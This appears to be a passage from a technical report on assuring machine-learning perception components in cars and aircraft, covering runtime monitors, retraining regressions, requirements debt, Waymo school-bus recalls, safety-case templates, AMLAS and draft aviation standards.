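*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) brings these three types of monitor into one framework, naming them ODD, out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope monitors. System safety researchers developed the first type, and machine learning researchers worked on the other two, often calling both "out-of-distribution".

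The framework separates three sets of images: those within the ODD, those that resemble the training data, and those on which the model is correct. In theory, the first two sets can differ. Suppose a team trains a lane detector on a public image collection that includes city streets at night but no concrete motorways, while the ODD covers all motorways in daylight. An input monitor built from that collection would accept a city street at night, which is outside the ODD, and might reject a concrete motorway in daylight, which is inside it.

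On the city street, the car should not use the component at all, however familiar the image. On the concrete motorway, the component is required to work, so the team must collect more data or remove concrete from the ODD. Nobody can draw the third boundary exactly, because that would require the correct answer for every possible image. A model may work on concrete without having been trained on any, and may fail on ordinary asphalt.

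Dario and colleagues found such a mismatch in their own application, which locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They defined the ODD partly by a cone of permitted approaches, with limits on the aircraft's distance, path and tilt. Of the 12,212 synthetic images in the public training set, only 7,868, or about 64%, were inside the cone. They removed the rest before training.

### How well the monitors worked for runway detection

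The conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and tilt against the cone. The ODD also requires clear daylight, but the monitor could not check for this because the data set contains no weather information. The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and rejected images with values at the extremes of the training range. The model monitor recorded the network's internal values for correct detections, drew boxes around groups of these values and rejected any detection whose values were outside the boxes.

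The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least 70% of their combined area. The final column below is calculated from the published results.

| Monitors in use | Images with an error, rejected | Images with an error, accepted | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
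|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors removed almost half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement one another. But they removed these errors largely by rejecting a great many images. The three monitors rejected 40.8% of the test set. Rejecting the same share at random would have removed

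40.8% × 20.2% ≈ 8.2%

of the images as errors, compared with the 9.7% that the monitors removed. A pilot who used the system only when all the monitors accepted the image would still get a wrong result about 18% of the time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the conditions monitor, which should reject images outside the ODD even when the model is right. The model monitor was the most selective, since nearly 38% of the images it rejected contained an error. Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

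They then altered the test images with five effects, including fog, blur and noise, at three strengths each. The position data stayed the same, so the conditions monitor could not detect the changes.

- With the mildest noise, the input monitor rejected practically every image, although the model was right on 68% of them.
- In the densest fog, it rejected about 95%, while the model's error rate rose only to 29.3%.
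- With medium frosted blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of images. The input and model monitors together accepted most of these, leaving errors in 27.5% of the full set.
- With the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the model monitor caught errors in only 4.7% of the set.

Dario and colleagues accept the many rejections because such images are rare in practice. In their application, rejecting foggy images is also correct because the ODD excludes fog, so the input monitor caught a violation that the conditions monitor could not measure. For a car that must work in fog, the same rejections would be a serious fault, and the team would need to include foggy images in the data that define what is normal.

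### Combining uncertainty with the ODD in valet parking

A model's uncertainty is easier to interpret alongside the current conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) combine the two in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, for a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while moving. They trace how conditions such as rain or poor light could lead to a collision, then turn the result into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. The network combines whether the conditions suit the object detector, how fully the training data cover the relevant scenarios, and how uncertain the model is. They measure that uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs.

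If it starts to rain, the network updates its confidence in the detector. For lane centering, the same uncertainty value could lead to lower confidence in heavy rain than in sunshine, because the team had few images of heavy rain. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and engineers can revise them with operating data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in the CARLA driving simulator but did not measure whether low confidence predicted errors.

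They also use simulated drives to revise the ODD's boundaries. They train a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to identify the conditions in which the car stayed safe. People must review the result because the published rules can contradict each other. In otherwise identical conditions, one rule places speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it unless the rain is very heavy. The two rules therefore conflict at 60 km/h in light rain, for example.

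### From an event to a revised definition

Suppose the sun comes out after rain and a tar seam shines like paint. The detector classifies it as the left lane line, the car drifts, and the driver takes over. The team needs a record that begins several seconds before the takeover and includes the video, the outputs of the detector, tracker and controller, the monitors' values, the weather and the software version. Without the intermediate outputs, engineers could not tell whether a false lane line or a steering error caused the drift.

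The team can then look for the fault in the following order.

| Possible fault | What points to it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Function statement | Reviewers cannot agree on the correct output, or the output met the statement and still endangered the car | Define the output and check that the tracker can use it |
| Situation list | The correct output is clear, but nobody listed the situation | Add the situation, or exclude it and give the car a way to recognise it |
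| Data | The situation is on the list, but the training data contain few examples or wrong labels | Collect or relabel images |
| Model | The definition and data cover the situation, but the model still fails on similar images | Retrain or redesign the model, or add a check elsewhere |

The order matters because annotators cannot label new images consistently until the function statement defines what counts as a line. The statement is clear in the tar-seam case, since a seam is not a lane marking. The list may include wet roads and low sun even though no one considered that seams shine when the two occur together. More than one row can apply, and the cause may be outside the component, for example in a tracker that accepts a new line too quickly.

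The car may need protection before the team has finished. The driverless-taxi company Waymo has used temporary restrictions to provide it. In April 2026, one of its cars detected a flooded section of a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company responded the same day by no longer letting its cars drive at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA reported that Waymo had also restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy for another fault, which could let cars enter closed freeway construction zones. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resuming freeway driving on 25 June (Waymo, 2026). A lane-centering team could likewise switch the function off on wet roads in low sun, if the car can measure both conditions.

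After the change, the team needs to test with new recordings of shining seams from other roads, since it may have used the original event for training. It must also repeat the tests of the whole car and the tests for the old situations, with a separate result for each situation.

The monitors also need checking after retraining. Retraining changes the network's internal values, so a model monitor based on the old values may reject correct detections or accept wrong ones. If the team rebuilds the input monitor from the enlarged training set, it will accept more kinds of image, even if the model has not learned to handle them.

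### Why retraining for one situation changes others

A model uses many of the same parameters for every image, so a change that helps with worn paint can also alter its response to tar seams. Suppose, for example, that a detector has a single adjustable number, a threshold, and reports a line whenever the contrast with the road exceeds it. The contrast of worn paint is spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.40, and that of tar seams between 0.10 and 0.30.

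With a threshold of 0.30, the detector finds half of the worn lines and reports no tar seams as lines. The team lowers the threshold to 0.25 to find more worn paint. The detector now finds three quarters of the worn lines, but it also reports a quarter of the seams as lines, which the team did not intend. A real network has far more parameters and can learn other differences between paint and tar, but training does not guarantee that it will keep using those differences when the data change.

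A new version can improve the overall score and still get worse in one situation. Suppose the old version misses the line in 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one misses it in 80. The new version may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40. Suppose also that 500 of the test images show fresh paint at night, and that the old version missed the line in 5 of them. If the new version still misses those 5 and all 40 new errors are in this group, the miss rate there has risen from 1% to 9%. The team should therefore compare the two versions image by image and examine every image that only the new version gets wrong.

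Developers may knowingly accept worse performance in some situations. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026), one machine learning engineer said that a regression had to be justified by a more important improvement elsewhere. This policy is reasonable if every situation also has its own limit on how far performance can fall. Otherwise, a gain on worn paint could justify almost any loss at night.

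### When requirements fall behind the model

Repeated revisions can leave the written definition out of date. In 2025, Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers about automotive perception. They call the incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements that accumulate when a team changes the software without updating and checking its documents "requirements debt".

One form is semantic drift, in which a requirement no longer describes what the system does. Suppose the lane detector's function statement still covers only visible paint, but developers have retrained the model on labels that continue lane lines behind lorries. The tracker team could not tell from the statement that some lines are now guesses. Another form is a validation backlog, which grows when software updates arrive faster than the team can verify them. New sensors add to the backlog because engineers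 have to recalibrate the software that combines sensor data.

Saeeda and Abraham recommend a register of overdue checks. For the lane detector, the team might record that it changed the camera in March and has not yet repeated the snow tests. They also suggest updating the safety case whenever developers retrain the model or the data change. A team could enforce both by refusing to release a new model until someone has reviewed the function statement, the situation list and the open entries in the register.

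The interviews cannot establish how common these problems are or whether outdated requirements caused perception errors. Saeeda and Abraham acknowledge that the results are not statistically generalisable. Their paper links requirements debt to more false positives and missed detections, but they did not measure either. To test this causal claim, researchers would have to follow projects over time and compare overdue checks with later faults. Some of the published quotations also give weak support for the paper's claims. The one for delayed re-verification is a prediction that computing will move "from binaries into quantum".

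### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software change that altered behaviour in a situation the cars already recognised. Waymo filed the report with NHTSA in December 2025, and it covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still extended.

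The software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off. According to Waymo, this had not happened before that release.

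Waymo found the first known event by monitoring its fleet. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

This is the manufacturer's account, and the form's field for the cause is blank. The report does not identify a faulty requirement, or state whether the changed prediction method was a trained model or whether anyone had tested the release with stopped school buses. The correction stops the software from putting "do not block the bus" ahead of "remain stationary", which suggests, but does not establish, that the earlier design did not rank these duties correctly in every case. One can also infer, again without confirmation, that the release tests either lacked a suitable school-bus scenario or ended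 before the car moved off.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo had finished installing the correction. In clear, dry daylight, a car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, and the account does not explain why the assistant gave that answer.

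The data may also have contributed to the incidents. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the Austin school district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests the company wanted better examples of bus signals, but it does not show that a recognition error caused any of the incidents.

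On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) includes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure, because even the first known event did not lead to one. A better test of the correction would record every encounter with a stopped school bus and calculate the share in which the car moved off too early.

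## Judging whether the definition is good enough

An assessor who did not help build the lane detector must decide whether its function statement, situation list, requirements and test results justify using it in the car. Good test results are not enough, because a system can pass a test of the wrong requirement, as SMIRK did when it braked but still hit the pedestrian.

The assessor therefore needs a way to judge the requirements themselves. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory. The templates cover autonomous systems with learned components, and one deals with requirements.

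### Well defined, complete and valid

A system that meets its requirements is acceptably safe only if those requirements capture everything that safety depends on. The template supports this with claims that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid.

Well-defined requirements are unambiguous, verifiable, consistent with one another and feasible. In Bloomfield and colleagues' view, most of a learned component's detailed requirements come from its training data, so the labels must meet similar criteria and the data must also be representative. An assessor can check part of this without running the lane detector, by asking two people from outside the team to read the function statement, look at the same twenty difficult images and write down the output they expect. If they disagree about a line behind a lorry, the definition of "visible" needs to be clearer.

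A complete set of requirements covers every applicable safety issue, including those that arise in maintenance. The main evidence is a matrix that links each known hazard to the requirements that address it. For the hazard "the car follows a removed line in roadworks", the matrix should point to the detector's conflict flag and to the tracker's rule for choosing a line. The matrix shows when a known hazard has no requirement, but it omits hazards that nobody thought of. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that nobody can claim completeness with absolute assurance except in trivial cases. They therefore also ask for evidence that the analysts were qualified and that they covered previously encountered hazards.

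Valid requirements reduce the risk to a level that is both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". In the UK, the second condition means that developers must adopt any practicable measure that lowers the risk. Wrong assumptions can make a requirement invalid. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of assuming that pedestrians always use crossings, which resembles the gap in Uber's design before the Tempe crash.

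One claim can fail while another holds. The requirement "The detector shall report two lines in every image" is clear and easy to test, but it is invalid because the correct output on a snow-covered road is "empty". A limit on position error can be valid while the set of requirements it belongs to is incomplete, for example because none of them covers false lines.

### Which doubts the mitigations remove

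Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a test in which the detector misses a clearly visible line. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim that may still be true, such as test images that came from the same drives as the training images. Experts from Adelard and industry looked for defeaters in two workshops, and their list for requirements has 18 entries. The entries on traceability, allocation and test cases matter most for the lane detector's definition.

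**Traceability.** Engineers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but usually not to the part of the network that implements it. They can show that the detector handles particular images of worn paint, but not worn paint in general. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest tracing more tests to each requirement, testing the effects of every change, and stating more clearly which cases the component can and cannot detect.

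More tests reduce the doubt but can't remove it, because they cover only a sample of the possible images. A clearer requirement can remove the doubt about a particular case by excluding it. If the requirement excludes paint below a measurable contrast, nobody has to show that the detector finds such paint, but another part of the system must then cope without that detection. The assessor can check traceability by following one requirement, such as the conflict flag, to its training images, tests and results. If the requirement can be traced only to "the training set", the team cannot tell which tests to repeat after relabelling some of the images.

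It can be hard to divide a requirement between learned and conventional components, and the learned component may then perform worse than its share requires. Proposed mitigations include adding monitors, with conservative estimates of how well they work, or changing the requirement to something achievable.

A safeguard removes the doubt about a failure only if it prevents that failure regardless of what the learned component does. A limit on how fast the steering angle can change prevents an abrupt swerve even if the detector's output is completely wrong, but it does not prevent a slow drift along an old line. Monitors designed to recognise the detector's errors only reduce the doubt. In the runway study, the three monitors together accepted about half of the images with errors.

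Relaxing the detector's requirement means another component has to do more. If the detector may lose the line for one second longer, the tracker has to guide the car for another 31 m at the speed in the York study. The assessor should check that someone has tightened the tracker's requirement to match and has shown that the tracker can meet it.

**Test cases.** A tester cannot derive a test from a requirement that is too broad or ambiguous. Bloomfield and colleagues propose reviewing the test cases, adding more, testing at several levels and improving the requirement. Adding tests does little by itself, because each new test needs an expected output. A clearer requirement can define that output, for instance when there are three candidate lines. The team still has to show that its tests represent real roadworks.

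Bloomfield and colleagues observe that a failed attempt to write a test can expose a bad requirement. An assessor should therefore ask the team which tests it tried and failed to write. It would be surprising if a team working on roadworks and worn paint had none.

The Adelard report acknowledges that a mitigation may only reduce a defeater's impact, or may change what the safety case claims. But in its diagrams a defeater becomes an ordinary claim once evidence supports the response to it, so a reader of the finished diagram may not see how much doubt remains. The team can avoid this by recording the remaining doubt beside each response, for example "no tests with white temporary lines".

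### The step from system to component in AMLAS and SACE

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the University of York's AMLAS method as six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The first two stages move from the system to the component.

In the scoping stage, the team starts from the system's safety requirements and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component. It then writes safety requirements for the component without mentioning machine learning or its metrics. In the requirements stage, it turns these into requirements for the model, including at least one for performance and one for robustness. The team validates these model requirements through expert review, or by simulating a system whose model meets them and checking whether the system is safe.

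An AMLAS argument includes an explicit assumption that earlier safety work identified the right requirements for the component, but AMLAS does not supply the evidence for it. Paterson and colleagues therefore recommend combining AMLAS with guidance on the wider system, such as York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE). An assessor who receives only an AMLAS argument should ask for the system-level argument that supports this assumption.

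The paper's stop-sign example shows what to check at this step. It sets the same limits on missed and false signs as Hawkins's example and also requires the component to place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. Paterson and colleagues then combine these requirements into one target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For a single type of sign, this score is roughly the precision averaged over recall from 0 to 1. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough.

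A model can meet this target and still break the component's requirement. If it finds the sign in 92% of images and never reports a false one, its score is

0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.92.

The model passes even though it misses the sign in 8% of images and the component is allowed to miss it in at most 5%. The example goes against Paterson and colleagues' own warning that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance.

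Their proposed justification for the position limit also has a gap. They would show that a box overlap too poor for the model's target also breaks the 1.2 m limit. But safety requires showing that every position error above 1.2 m makes the model fail its target. Otherwise the model can pass while placing signs too far from their true positions. An assessor can apply the same check to any derivation by looking for a model that would meet every target and still break a requirement one level up. For the lane detector, an example would be a model that misses few lines overall, but with all the misses in one long stretch.

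The robustness requirement extends the target to different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The listed values give

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations, and the example requires data for each viable one. The reported analysis found too few images with heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. That corrects a shortage in one feature, but it does not show that the data include heavy rain together with glare and a damaged sign. The assessor should ask for the count by combination.

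AMLAS leaves several decisions to the developer, including how many missed signs are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The developer also needs a complete ODD, but Paterson and colleagues describe assuring its completeness as a subject of ongoing research. They list three further open questions: how to define precise metrics, how to justify the properties required of the data, and how to monitor whether the requirements and evidence remain valid.

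Following AMLAS does not guarantee a sound definition. SMIRK's safety case used it, yet one of its tests allowed three times the failure rate in the written requirement. Paterson and colleagues also describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly classify a case as positive but mark too little of the affected tissue. The developers discovered this new hazard during deployment, which led them to reconsider the hazard analysis. A comparable hazard for the lane detector would be correctly locating a line that belongs to the old road layout.

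### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800 is a published specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in cars. Hawkins's application of it uses the same stop-sign limits as the AMLAS paper. This agreement doesn't independently support the limits, because Hawkins co-wrote the AMLAS paper. That paper also lists ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. The limits still depend on the developer's own analysis, so an assessor should ask for that analysis even if the developer claims to follow the specification.

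The corresponding aviation standard is still a draft. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and SAE International, a US-based standards body, are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) and were working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's latest annual report (2026) still lists the standard as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. Until the standard is published, a claim of compliance can refer only to a particular draft.

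The August 2025 draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. This is close to the boundary that Lewis and colleagues draw around a component. The committee's presentation and the Adelard report both note that engineers can trace conventional source code to functional requirements, but not the low-level design that a machine has learned.

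In response, the draft calls for system-level requirements on performance, data quality and process, and limits where developers may use it. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in operation. Aviation grades the rigour of development from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E. Developers cannot use the draft if the hazard assessment requires more rigour than level C. A similar limit for cars might exclude lane centering, since leaving a motorway lane can kill people, unless the driver's supervision counted as a sufficient safeguard.

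The committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety claims from performance claims because safety depends on the system, its surroundings and its hazards. The two views are compatible if each threshold is derived from a hazard.

Guidance from EASA, the European regulator, is also provisional. The 2024 second issue of its concept paper sets objectives for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA does not present the paper as definitive or detailed guidance, but can refer to it in individual certification projects. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue for comment, which adds further techniques and more advanced automation (EASA, 2026).

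Formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, and the public comment period closed in March 2026. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that responses to the comments were still pending. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

Regulators and researchers elsewhere describe a similar gap. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* finds the existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, describes great potential in uses such as collision avoidance but also uncertainty about how to certify them confidently. Aviation assessors therefore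 have to judge more of the argument themselves instead of relying on compliance with an established standard.

### Questions for the assessor

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Sign of an inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do different readers expect the same output? | Independent answers to the same difficult images | Readers disagree about hidden or removed lines |
| Does every known hazard lead to a requirement on a named component? | A matrix of hazards, requirements and components | "The tracker handles this", with no matching tracker requirement |
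| Why does the situation list leave a condition out? | A reason for each exclusion and a way for the car to recognise the condition | "Excluded", with no reason |
| Could a model meet its targets and still endanger the car? | The derivation of each target, with units and assumptions | One average score, or a limit with no derivation |
| Does the detector work in each situation? | Separate results, with the number of independent cases | A pooled pass rate, or video frames counted as cases |
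| Do the results apply to this version? | A list of changes since the tests, and the repeated results | The tests predate a new camera or retraining |
| Which doubts remain? | A list of remaining doubts and who accepted them | "More testing" closes every defeater |

### When to narrow the permitted use

If an answer is inadequate, the assessor can ask for more evidence or allow the component only in some of its situations. Asking for more evidence is better when the team can get it in a reasonable time and it could change the decision. For example, if the team has tested the detector on only three drives at dusk, it can record more drives.

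More tests do not help when the team cannot say what the correct output is. Until the tracker has a rule for choosing between two sets of lines, a thousand more roadworks images will not show that lane centering is safe at roadworks. The assessor should exclude roadworks until the team has written and tested the rule. Excluding a situation also makes sense when the detector has a known fault that the team cannot correct soon.

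Some failure rates are too low to demonstrate practically by test driving. A team would need about 300 million hours of representative driving without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in 10⁸ hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years. Restricting the cars to dry roads would not shorten this, because the required rate per hour would be the same. Restricting them to low speeds could help if a lane departure then did less harm and the team could justify allowing a higher failure rate. Otherwise, the team needs a different kind of evidence or an independent safeguard.

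An exclusion works only if the car can recognise the excluded condition and respond safely. The car can use a light sensor to enforce a restriction to daylight. Snow on the road is harder to recognise, particularly if the car relies on the lane detector to notice it, because the restriction then depends on the component whose reliability is in doubt. The team could instead have the car switch lane centering off below a certain temperature. This would exclude many clear roads, but the car can enforce it with a thermometer, and the team can set the limit cautiously.

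Each boundary also creates a new situation, in which the driver has to take over as the car crosses it. Switching a function off whenever the car enters a shadow might cause more danger through repeated handovers than it prevents. The assessor should ask how often the car would cross the boundary on ordinary journeys and how much warning the driver would get.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limited deployment to gain confidence, for example when a team cannot find practicable design measures to reduce the risk. In that case, they also advise considering not deploying the system if the team cannot show that the risk is tolerable. They recognise that risk may be higher for a period during early use, and that someone would have to judge this acceptable, probably with the help of a quantitative model.

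Limited use gives evidence only about the conditions it includes. A year of driving on dry motorways does not show how well the detector works on wet ones. Before approving a trial, the assessor should have the team state what it will measure, how much driving the trial needs, and which results would widen the permission or end it. The team must also explain the limits to whoever accepts the risk and to the drivers, who may otherwise expect the car to steer through roadworks.
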